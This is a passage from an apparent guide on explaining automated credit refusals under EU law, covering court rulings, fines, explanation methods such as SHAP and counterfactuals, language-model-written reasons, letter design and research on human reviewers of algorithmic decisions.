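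The rule stops the company from deciding whether its own claim is valid, but according to the legal commentary, consumers still cannot get protected details directly. They may have to wait for a complaint or lawsuit to end, and the authority may then agree with the company.

The lender should be able to give a useful answer without revealing the secret parts of its scoring formula. Telling one applicant how one unpaid card affected their score reveals very little about the whole formula. If the lender buys its model, the contract should let it pass the seller's confidential details to an authority. Otherwise the lender may have to choose between breaking the contract and breaching the GDPR.

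Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that each answer must address the person's own case. It added that it could impose fines.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so the case returned to the Vienna court to specify what CK should receive. On 28 May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling in a separate case and gave a credit agency four weeks to explain its automated scoring and state more precisely why it processed the complainant's data. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had denied making automated decisions and had claimed trade secrets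 without identifying them or submitting them to the court, despite repeated requests. The complaint dated from December 2018, more than six years before the order.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited the right. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score in 2019. A lower court found that the company could automatically refuse to let customers with bad scores pay by invoice or instalments, but did not find that it had refused this customer. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June because Article 15(1)(h) requires an actual automated decision with a significant effect. A year earlier, the OLG Nürnberg, a German appeal court, had taken a similar view of Article 22 in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025).

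A refused applicant can point to the refusal, so this limit mainly affects people who want to know how an agency scores them before they apply for anything. These people can still get a copy of their data.

### When an employee takes the final decision

*Dun & Bradstreet* concerns solely automated decisions. If an employee with real influence over the decision refuses the loan, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from the high-risk systems in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

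The last condition depends partly on the applicant's own view. Someone who believes the model discriminated against them clearly meets it. The applicant with the merged file probably meets it too, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. Someone who only thinks the lender was too cautious has a weaker claim.

Article 86 requires the lender to explain the decision as well as the model's part in it. Suppose a score of 470 sends an application to a reviewer, who refuses it because the applicant's income has recently fallen. An explanation of the score alone would leave out the deciding reason, so the reviewer has to record that reason, as they would for an American refusal letter.

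Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR now provides most of it for fully automated refusals. For consumer loans, Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive lets applicants request an explanation whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if an employee makes the decision. Article 86 therefore adds little for the lender's ordinary personal loans. It matters more for a sole trader's business loan, or for a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading a model's ranking. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can also make exceptions to Article 86.

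The lender can write one answer that covers the procedure, the person's data, the role of the model and the reviewer's reasons, and use it under all these laws. It then does not have to work out the exact overlap between them for every applicant.

### Fines and orders over missing explanations

Authorities were already penalising poor explanations before the Court of Justice ruled. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain properly why it had automatically refused a credit card application. The applicant had a good credit score and a high, regular income. When he asked for the reasons, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring and would not say why it considered him a poor risk. The authority found that he therefore could not meaningfully contest the refusal.

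In a similar case in 2025, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing, and did not properly answer when they asked why. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* concludes from recent cases that boilerplate explanations are not enough. Both fines are far smaller than Uber's, which also penalised poor information.

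The customers in both cases had good credit, so they had obvious reason to suspect a mistake. Someone with a late payment on file might accept a wrong refusal without asking about it. Complaints probably uncover only some failures, so a lender should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its letters are clear.

An Austrian case from 2025 shows that a company can have good grounds to automate and still break the law by failing to explain. An energy supplier sent a new customer a welcome email and then, within a minute, a refusal based on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. In its decision, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) accepted that the supplier needed automation. It calculated that checking 6,000 applications a month at 30 minutes each would take about 18 full-time employees. (It counted every application, so a lender that could review only its refusals has a weaker argument.)

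The supplier nevertheless breached Articles 13, 14 and 15. Its privacy policy did not mention automated decisions, and when the customer asked about the logic, it referred him to the agency's information about the score. The agency had breached its own duties to inform him and had no exception under Article 22. The authority gave both companies four weeks to provide a proper answer, with these contents:

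- the specific personal data behind the score and the statistical principles of the calculation
- the importance of each input and its influence on the result
- the possible effects of the score on making, carrying out or ending a contract
- all of this in a form that an average person can understand and easily find

The authority also noted that a company cannot make up for a missing advance notice by supplying the information later. Delay can cost the customer money too. The supplier offered this customer a different tariff twelve weeks after the refusal, but he had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

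### A checklist for the lender

Magenta's *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung bei T-Mobile Austria GmbH* (2026), a two-page notice from an Austrian mobile operator, is a useful model for the advance notice. It names the credit agency, lists the data Magenta sends to it, and gives the range of each score. It also discloses some facts customers might not expect, such as that moving house can change their score and that the agency ignores their income. Customers learn that the check can end in acceptance, refusal or a manual review, and that they can ask for a person to review a refusal.

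The notice gives no cut-off scores and leaves out the exact calculation because it is the agency's trade secret. It also confusingly lists fraud as a ground for refusal, even though a match with past fraud patterns always leads to a manual review. Because everyone gets the same notice, it could not serve as the answer to a refused customer who asks about their own case.

The lender's advance notice should contain:

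- whether the model decides alone or an employee takes the decision, and which applications follow each route
- the kinds of data it uses and their sources, including the name of any credit agency
- the main factors that raise or lower the score, and any that applicants would wrongly expect to count
- the possible outcomes, including worse terms as well as refusal
- how to reach a person, send evidence, contest the decision and request an explanation

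Its answer to a refused applicant should contain:

- the score it actually used, the date, and how the score led to the refusal
- a copy of the applicant's data, with the source of each entry, so that they can spot someone else's unpaid card
- the inputs that counted most against them, and by how much
- a change that would have led to approval, and how long that advice will hold. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of an applicant who needs two years to save the suggested amount and assumes that being older will not affect the result
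- the reviewer's own reasons, if an employee took part
- a description of anything the lender has withheld as a trade secret, and the authority to which the applicant can complain
- a direct way to dispute the data or the decision, with the deadline for the lender's reply

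## Choosing and writing the explanation

The lender can work out in several ways which inputs counted most against an applicant and what change would have led to approval, and the method affects what the applicant can do with the answer. A scorecard small enough to check by hand shows how:

Score = 42 + 0.01 × monthly income in euros − 8 × missed payments − 0.5 × debt ratio in per cent

The debt ratio is the share of monthly income spent on debt payments. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. One applicant earns €2,400 a month, has two missed payments on file and spends 30% of their income on debt payments. Their score is 42 + 24 − 16 − 15 = 35, so the lender refuses the loan.

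### Three explanations of one refusal

The lender could give the applicant the formula and the pass mark. The applicant can then redo the calculation and see how any change would affect the result, though under *Dun & Bradstreet* the lender must also explain the result in plain terms.

For models too complex to work through by hand, some methods look for a simple rule that holds near one applicant's data. LORE, which Prajescu and Confalonieri describe, uses the way a model's outputs respond to its inputs to produce an "if … then" rule for the decision and further rules for reaching a different one. Here the rule might be that, with two missed payments and a debt ratio of 30%, the lender refuses anyone earning less than €3,900. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, participants disagreed about how helpful LORE was but agreed that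 its format was unclear. One thought it "too difficult for a random bank consumer", and one suggestion was to add ordinary sentences.

Feature attribution instead divides the gap between this applicant and a reference applicant among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant earns €3,000, has 0.5 missed payments and a debt ratio of 25%, and so scores 55.5. The refused applicant scores 20.5 points less:

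| Input | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €3,000 | −6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −12 |
| Debt ratio | 30% | 25% | −2.5 |

The sum is easy because each input affects the score separately. Suppose the lender also deducts 6 points from anyone who has both more than one missed payment and a debt ratio above 28%. The applicant now scores 29, and it isn't obvious which input to attribute the extra 6-point deduction to.

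Shapley values, an idea from game theory, settle this by averaging. The calculation starts with the average applicant and switches the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time. If missed payments change before the debt ratio, the score falls by 12 points for missed payments and then by 8.5 for the debt ratio. In the opposite order, it falls by 2.5 for the debt ratio and then by 18 for missed payments. Averaging over all possible orders gives Shapley values of −15 for missed payments and −5.5 for the debt ratio. SHAP, a popular family of software methods, calculates or approximates these values for complex models.

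A counterfactual explanation says which change in the inputs would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard method. They wanted organisations to give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, including favourable ones. If x is the applicant's data, f the scoring function and y′ the desired score, the task is to find the data x′ that

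minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d is the distance between the applicant's real data, x, and the changed data, x′. The software looks for the nearest applicant who would have got the desired result. In practice, Wachter and colleagues minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term grows as the score, f(x′), moves away from the target, y′. They increase λ until the score is close enough to the target.

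Three single changes would take the applicant to 50 or more:

- no missed payments, which gives 51
- €1,500 more monthly income, which gives 50
- no debt, which gives 50

Which change is nearest depends on how the lender compares euros with missed payments. If it treats €500, one missed payment and ten points of debt ratio as equal steps, removing both missed payments takes two steps and the other changes take three each. If it counts €1,000 as one step instead, the income change takes only 1.5 steps and becomes the nearest, so the applicant gets different advice even though their circumstances and the model are the same.

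Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ. Large changes then count for less on inputs that vary a lot, and the method tends to produce advice to change only a few inputs. But if most applicants have no missed payments, the deviation for that input is zero and the formula divides by zero.

The software must also search only possible values. Without this limit, it would suggest that this applicant have 0.125 missed payments, because that gives exactly 50. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a model that predicted law students' grades. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but some counterfactuals gave it values such as 0.3 or −1. They solved it by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the nearest result.

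| Explanation | What it lets the applicant do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Check the sum and try any change | Whether the recorded data are right |
| Feature attribution | See which entries to check first | How large a change is enough |
| Counterfactual | Aim for a specific result | Other ways to get there, and the effect of smaller changes |

Attributions are the easiest of these to misread. A −12 beside missed payments compares the applicant with an average applicant, who has half a missed payment. Clearing the missed payments would add 16 points and raise the score to 51, but an applicant who sees the −12 might conclude that it would add only 12 and give 47, which is still a refusal.

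### Advice that the applicant can use

All three single changes are correct, but none is easy to make. The applicant can't undo a payment they really missed, an extra €1,500 would raise their income by 62.5%, and few people who need a loan can pay off all their debts first.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind such advice. The first is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. The second is that the spread of the data is a fair way to compare different changes. The third is that decisions elsewhere in the person's life can be ignored, so the advice might be to take a second job even if the person would lose a benefit by doing so. The fourth is that the model stays the same, has only two outcomes, and has an output that keeps moving in the same direction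 as an input rises. If the lender raises its pass mark to 53 next spring, it will again refuse an applicant who has followed the advice exactly.

The inputs also affect one another. The applicant's debt payments are 30% of €2,400, or €720 a month. If their income rises and the payments stay the same, the debt ratio falls. At an income of €3,450 a month, the ratio is about 21% and the score just passes 50, so the applicant needs about €1,050 more a month. A counterfactual that holds everything else fixed gives €1,500, which overstates the required rise by more than 40%.

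Combined changes may be more realistic. An income of €3,200 with a debt ratio of 16% also gives 50, even with both missed payments on file. The lender could offer two or three such combinations, or a calculator with the applicant's figures filled in.

Suppose one of the missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name. Correcting the error raises the score by 8 points to 43, which is still a refusal. A letter that named only missed payments as the main reason would be accurate but would lead the applicant to expect approval after the correction. The correction is still worth making because, if the income and debt figures could change separately, the applicant would then need only €700 more a month instead of €1,500.

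*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) centers on the distinction between changing a future decision and getting a past one revoked. Telling someone to earn more assumes that the refusal was right. Someone who wants to contest it needs evidence that it may have been wrong, and a counterfactual reveals an error in the data only by luck. If the software picks income, the applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment never hears about that payment. Huang and Grote would instead show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. A list of two dated payments guides people to errors more directly than a counterfactual does, although Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would do this too.

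### How explanations go wrong

Attribution methods often explain the same decision differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, SHAP's and LIME's ten most important inputs had eight in common, but in a different order. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around a case, ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings covered the whole model, but explanations for individual applicants also differ between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

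Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. In the example with the extra 6-point deduction, a method that resets one input at a time to the average, leaving the others as they are, would attribute 18 points to missed payments and 8.5 to the debt ratio. It counts the extra 6 points twice, whereas Shapley values split them. *GRANITE* (2026), a paper on reconciling attribution methods, identifies such interactions and correlated inputs as the two main sources of disagreement. The lender should therefore choose its method and reference applicant before it sees any cases, and check that both suit the question applicants are asking.

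Disagreement between equally good models is harder to dismiss. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 pairwise comparisons on 24 datasets and found that tree-based and linear models gave systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same people and give them different reasons, each accurate for that lender's model. An attribution describes how a model reached its score and is weak evidence of what makes someone a risky borrower.

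An explanation can also misdescribe the model. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a doctor looks at a plot of SHAP values from a model that predicts heart disease. The values for age rise with age, so the doctor would expect an older patient to get a higher prediction. But for one patient, raising the age lowers the prediction, because it also changes how much the other inputs count. SHAP values show exactly how the prediction responds to each input only when the inputs act separately, as they do in the three-input scorecard. This is a good reason to use a simple scorecard whenever it predicts about as well as the alternative.

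A lender can also mislead applicants by choosing among true explanations. Suppose its model deducted 15 points for living in a certain postcode. A different postcode would have been enough for approval, but so would a higher income, and the lender would rather mention income. Huang and Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking". In Wachter and colleagues' law school model, several counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that race affected their predicted grades. Presenting only a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged could hide that effect, because it describes just one way to change the result and does not show that race was irrelevant.

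Checking every possibility takes a lot of work because inputs have to be tested in combination as well as one at a time. A Black woman who was rejected might have succeeded as a white man but not as a white woman or a Black man. Ten suspect inputs give 1,023 combinations, counting each input on its own. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The number is limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. A lender should at least write down in advance its rule for selecting reasons and apply it to everyone.

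### Reasons written by a language model

If a lender has a language model write the letter, the letter may give a reason that did not affect the score. For example, it might give irregular income as the reason because the applicant is self-employed, even though the scorecard does not use employment status. The lender could catch this mistake by changing the status to "employed" and running the score again. If the score is still 35, employment status did not affect it and the stated reason is false.

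If a language model makes the decision, asking it why does not reliably explain the decision, because its answer is new text and not a record of what happened inside the model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) cites earlier studies that found such explanations often leave out factors that influenced the output.

Arunkumar V tested a different failure, in which the reason is true but acting on it does not help. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. A language model told them only about the assets. If they reduced their assets and applied again, they would be refused because of the home. The applicant with one wrongly recorded missed payment is in much the same position.

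The study covered 141,750 explanations that 20 language models wrote for refusals under seven sets of rules, some for US benefits and some for access to computer systems. It counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would have reversed the refusal. When there were several reasons for a refusal, the strongest commercial models gave useful explanations in 92% to 99% of cases and small open models in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

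This test is lenient because the explanation does not have to specify which change would work. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the person who had made the request, following the advice exactly would have succeeded for only 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model.

Asking for every applicable rule helped every open model that had much room to improve. Withholding the rules made results much worse. Gemma 4 31B, a strong open model, fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the housing rules. If a lender gives a language model only the application and the result, the model has to guess the reasons. The lender should calculate the reasons with the scoring software and use the language model only to word them. For a scorecard with three inputs, a fixed template would be safer still.

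Someone then has to check the letters, and it matters what they check for. Arunkumar V asked three language models to rate the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, including many that would still have left the person refused after acting on them. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, would rank a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time, compared with 62% for the question about correctness.

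### What people understand

A correct explanation can still mislead its reader. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. All nine could read off the most important inputs from a feature attribution, but four also thought the figures showed what would happen if an input increased, which an attribution does not show. Seven wrongly assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most. Showing several explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, because people tended to settle on one and use the others to confirm it.

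The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 participants. Each saw either feature attributions or curves showing how the score would change as one input varied. For some of the test questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Support before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, attributions | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
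| Explanation and a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that said what the explanation could not show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants with attributions and only a note did much better on questions the explanation could answer, getting 67.6% right. A lender that tested its letter with only those questions would think it was fairly clear.

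The improvement is large, and participants took the test without the chatbot. But beforehand they had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, and they spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group with only a note. Few refused applicants would do that voluntarily. Participants were also reading about strangers. Someone who has just been refused a loan may read more carefully, or may be too upset to do so.

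Evidence on which kind of explanation people find easiest is thinner. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants praised rules, 8 praised feature attributions and 6 praised counterfactuals. Counterfactuals also tended to go with lower understanding of the interface. The participants were judging loans, not applying for them, so the results are only a weak guide to what applicants need.

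*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gave people 32 loan scenarios and asked which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to the customer. A semi-factual explanation names a change that would not have altered the result, such as "Even with one missed payment fewer, you would have scored 43." The study reports that people prefer more elaborate versions. Preferring an explanation is different from understanding it, but this applicant clearly needs to know that one missed payment fewer would not have changed the result before calling a credit agency.

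Günther and colleagues propose Explanation Cards, which would print an explanation's limits next to it. They argue that someone who gets a counterfactual will usually assume three things: that making a bigger change than the one described also works, that the change still works if other circumstances shift a little, and that similar people get similar advice. With a complicated model, any of these can be false. The organisation that has the model can check them but the applicant cannot, so the proposal makes the organisation responsible for saying which ones are true.

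Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. A new job or another dependant could change the result, but housing and other credit make no difference. The card also says that applicants under 26.5 years old with similar finances get the same advice.

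The card is useful partly because it shows the strange condition about the checking account. An ordinary letter would have left it out, and the applicant might have opened a checking account to look more reliable. Anyone at the lender who read the card would also have reason to question the model. However, Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that stating the limits will help, but that many people will still be mistaken unless the card also answers their own question.

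### The same refusal, written twice

Here is a notice that the lender might send to the applicant who scored 35:

> We assessed your application using advanced analytics and cannot currently proceed with it. The main factors were problems in your payment history (−12), affordability (−6) and your debt-to-income ratio (−2.5). Improving your credit profile may lead to a different outcome. Section 9 of our privacy policy has more information.

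Everything in it is true. The next version describes the same decision:

> We have not approved your loan. A computer program made this decision on 1 December 2026. You scored 35 and needed 50.
>
> The main reason is that your credit file shows two missed payments: €45 due on 14 May 2026 and €60 due on 14 June 2026, both on a credit card ending 4417. Together they took 16 points off your score.
>
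> Is either payment wrong? Tell us by 15 January, online or by phone, and a person will check it. Removing one would raise your score to 43, which is still too low. Removing both would raise it to 51, which is enough.
>
> Are both correct? You would reach 50 with a monthly income of about €3,450 if your debt payments stayed at €720. You could also combine a smaller rise with lower debt payments. This holds until 31 March 2027, as long as you miss no more payments.
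>
> You can also ask a person to look at the whole decision again, even if the payments are correct.
>
> How we worked out your score | All the data we used and where it came from | Large print, audio and other formats

The second notice is about three times as long, but it is easier to use. The applicant can check the two payments against their own records and will immediately recognise if a card isn't theirs. The notice gives 16 points instead of the first notice's 12 because the applicant wants to know how many points the payments took off their score, not how they compare with an average person. It also separates people who should dispute the data from people who would have to change something, so an applicant with a wrong entry doesn't try to earn more when they should be correcting the entry.

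The notice is the first layer and contains what everyone needs. The links at the bottom lead to a page that shows the calculation and another that lists the data and their sources. The right to contest and the deadline belong on the first layer, since people who miss them there may lose their chance to contest. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, 77.5% of people's questions to the chatbots went beyond the explanation in front of them, so the lender should expect readers to want the other layers. It should name the links after people's questions, since "How we worked out your score" is easier to choose than "SHAP values".

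Article 12 of the GDPR requires clear and plain language. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied to consumer banking services since June 2025, more specifically limits information in those services to level B2 (upper intermediate) on the European scale of language ability. B2 is a sensible ceiling for a refusal letter. "Missed payment" is better than "adverse payment conduct", and "the share of your income that goes on debts" is better than "DTI".

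A plainly worded explanation can still be wrong. For example, a letter might say "Your income is too low" when the lender would have approved this applicant on the same income if they had missed no payments. Whoever edits the letter for style should therefore have the calculation at hand.

Accessibility affects the design as well as the wording. Many explanation tools draw red and green bars. Some colour-blind readers cannot tell these apart, and a screen reader cannot read them if the chart is only an image. The lender should put the chart's figures in the text, give tables proper headings, and make the calculator work from a keyboard. People without internet access need a phone number and a postal address. If someone asks for the letter in Braille, the deadline should run from the day they receive that version.

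### Who does the work

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, feared that the search for a right to explanation would at best be a distraction and at worst encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which everyone assumes people are protected because they have received information. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as privacy by design, impact assessments and certification.

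In a follow-up article, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) recommended more attention to judicial review and to agencies that act on users' behalf. They also argued that individual rights in privacy law have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person.

If each of the lender's 2,000 refused applicants spends half an hour trying to understand the letter and check the data, together they do 1,000 hours of unpaid work a month, equivalent to more than six full-time jobs, to find 200 mistakes. The people with the least time, money or confidence are probably the least likely to do this work. Software that flags credit files that contain two dates of birth could find some of the same mistakes without any effort from applicants.

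The best reply is that applicants know things no impact assessment would show, such as whose card it was. Huang and Grote add that replacing individual explanations with institutional checks leaves people with no say in decisions about their own lives. They suggest case workers who would know the model and the law and could help applicants decide what to ask. They admit that this costs money, and that advantaged people may be better able to use what they learn to game the system.

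A well-written notice also reduces the burden. If applicants need two minutes to check two dated payments, the total time falls from 1,000 hours to about 67. Edwards and Veale are still right about mistakes that no applicant could notice. If a missed payment lowers the score by 8 points when it should lower it by 5, every letter will accurately list the 8-point deduction, and the lender can discover the error only by studying how its borrowers repay.

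## Designing the reviewer's task and screen

A reviewer reading a single file cannot spot a badly weighted scorecard. But if the screen shows the right records and the reviewer has time to read them, they may well notice that a missed payment belongs to somebody else.

### What a reviewer needs

For review to be meaningful, a reviewer must have authority, competence, information and time, and must be able to disagree with the machine's output without suffering for it at work. Software can provide only part of what the reviewer needs.

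| The reviewer needs | What the screen can supply | What only the organisation can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A control that turns a refusal into an approval | A rule that reviewers may use it without asking a manager |
| Competence | The lending rules, definitions and practice cases | Hiring, training, and news of how past decisions turned out |
| Information | Credit entries with their sources, the applicant's letter, and warnings where records conflict | Access to other records, and permission to phone the applicant |
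| Time | A queue that puts the files most worth reading first | Enough reviewers for the number of files |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Controls that make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy | Targets and appraisals that do not punish reversals |

The last row is easy to get wrong. According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, reviewers may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct. A lender can create this fear without meaning to. If a reviewer approves a loan and the borrower defaults, the loss appears in the accounts, but probably nobody finds out when a reviewer confirms a mistaken refusal. A cautious employee will learn to confirm refusals. The lender should therefore judge reviewers on whether the file supported their decision, and check a sample of confirmed refusals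 as carefully as the approved loans that defaulted.

Experienced reviewers need these measures too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

### The case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all of them rely on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack.

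Much of the evidence concerns police and judges who had the authority to disagree with an algorithm and used that authority badly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail.

Green also thinks that oversight rules do harm by making poor algorithms look safe and shifting blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the chief of police all blamed the investigators. Green would instead require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

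Part of the difficulty comes from the job itself. An organisation usually buys a model because it predicts better than the employees do, and then asks them to spot the model's mistakes.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, measured the problem using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. They reported results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks that required choosing between set options, as a loan reviewer does.

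The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
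| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. That is a guess, but it fits the figures well.

The same three researchers have since studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the studies, which came to 420 papers by late October. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it is only indirect evidence about a scorecard.

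### The lender's arithmetic

Suppose the lender's reviewers read all 2,000 recommended refusals, catch 30% of the 200 mistaken ones and wrongly overturn 5% of the 1,800 correct ones. They correct 60 mistaken refusals, miss 140 and approve 90 people whom the lender should have refused. The lender ends up with 230 errors, more than the 200 it started with.

A 5% rate of wrong reversals sounds low, but there are nine sound refusals for every mistaken one. If c is the share of mistakes the reviewers catch and w is the share of sound refusals they wrongly overturn, then

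errors after review = 200 × (1 − c) + 1,800 × w

Review reduces errors only if w is less than c ÷ 9. Reviewers who catch 30% of the mistakes therefore reduce errors only if they overturn at most 3.3% of the sound refusals. In the example, 90 of the reviewers' 150 reversals are wrong, so a manager who checked a few at random would probably conclude that the model was better than the staff.

A better model makes the reviewers' task harder. If only 20 of the 2,000 refusals were mistakes, reviewers who caught six of them would have to make fewer than six wrong reversals among the other 1,980 to reduce the total number of mistakes.

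But if the lender thinks a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a bad loan, correcting 60 wrongful refusals outweighs approving 90 bad loans, and review is worth having even at these rates. The lender should decide how bad each error is relative to the other before it designs anything, because that determines how willing reviewers should be to overturn a refusal.

### When the advice discriminates

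Lawmakers also hope that reviewers will stop a biased system from discriminating. To test this, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, and did this twelve times.

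The applicants were real people from a group of 528 who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done. Some professionals decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals who had AI advice which kind of AI it came from, and showed them how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

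The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and they discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet the reviewers did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their own preferences shaped their choices about as strongly with AI as without it, so their decisions reflected some of the AI's bias and some of their own.

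In an American experiment, people followed the AI much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some could still be swayed by the AI even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

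The two results are probably compatible. Wilson and colleagues had matched the main candidates for quality, so the CVs gave participants little reason to reject a recommendation. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw applicants who differed in income, education and interview score, and they had opinions about all of these. A loan reviewer is likely to meet both situations. The reviewer will rely on the score when a file contains little information, but may follow a personal liking for certain kinds of applicant when it contains more.

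Clear rules on when to override would help with both. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for such guidance. They also said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, so a lender that wants reviewers to resist discrimination has to tell them this is part of their job. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases.

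The lender could set a rule that reviewers should overturn a refusal if a credit entry belongs to someone else, if the form left out income that the applicant can prove, or if the applicant has repaid a debt since the file was last updated. Reviewers would not be allowed to overturn a refusal just because the applicant seems reliable.

### Whether explanations help

Explanations alone do not reliably help reviewers reject wrong advice, and sometimes they lead reviewers to accept more of it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the clearest experiment on what might work better. The researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time.

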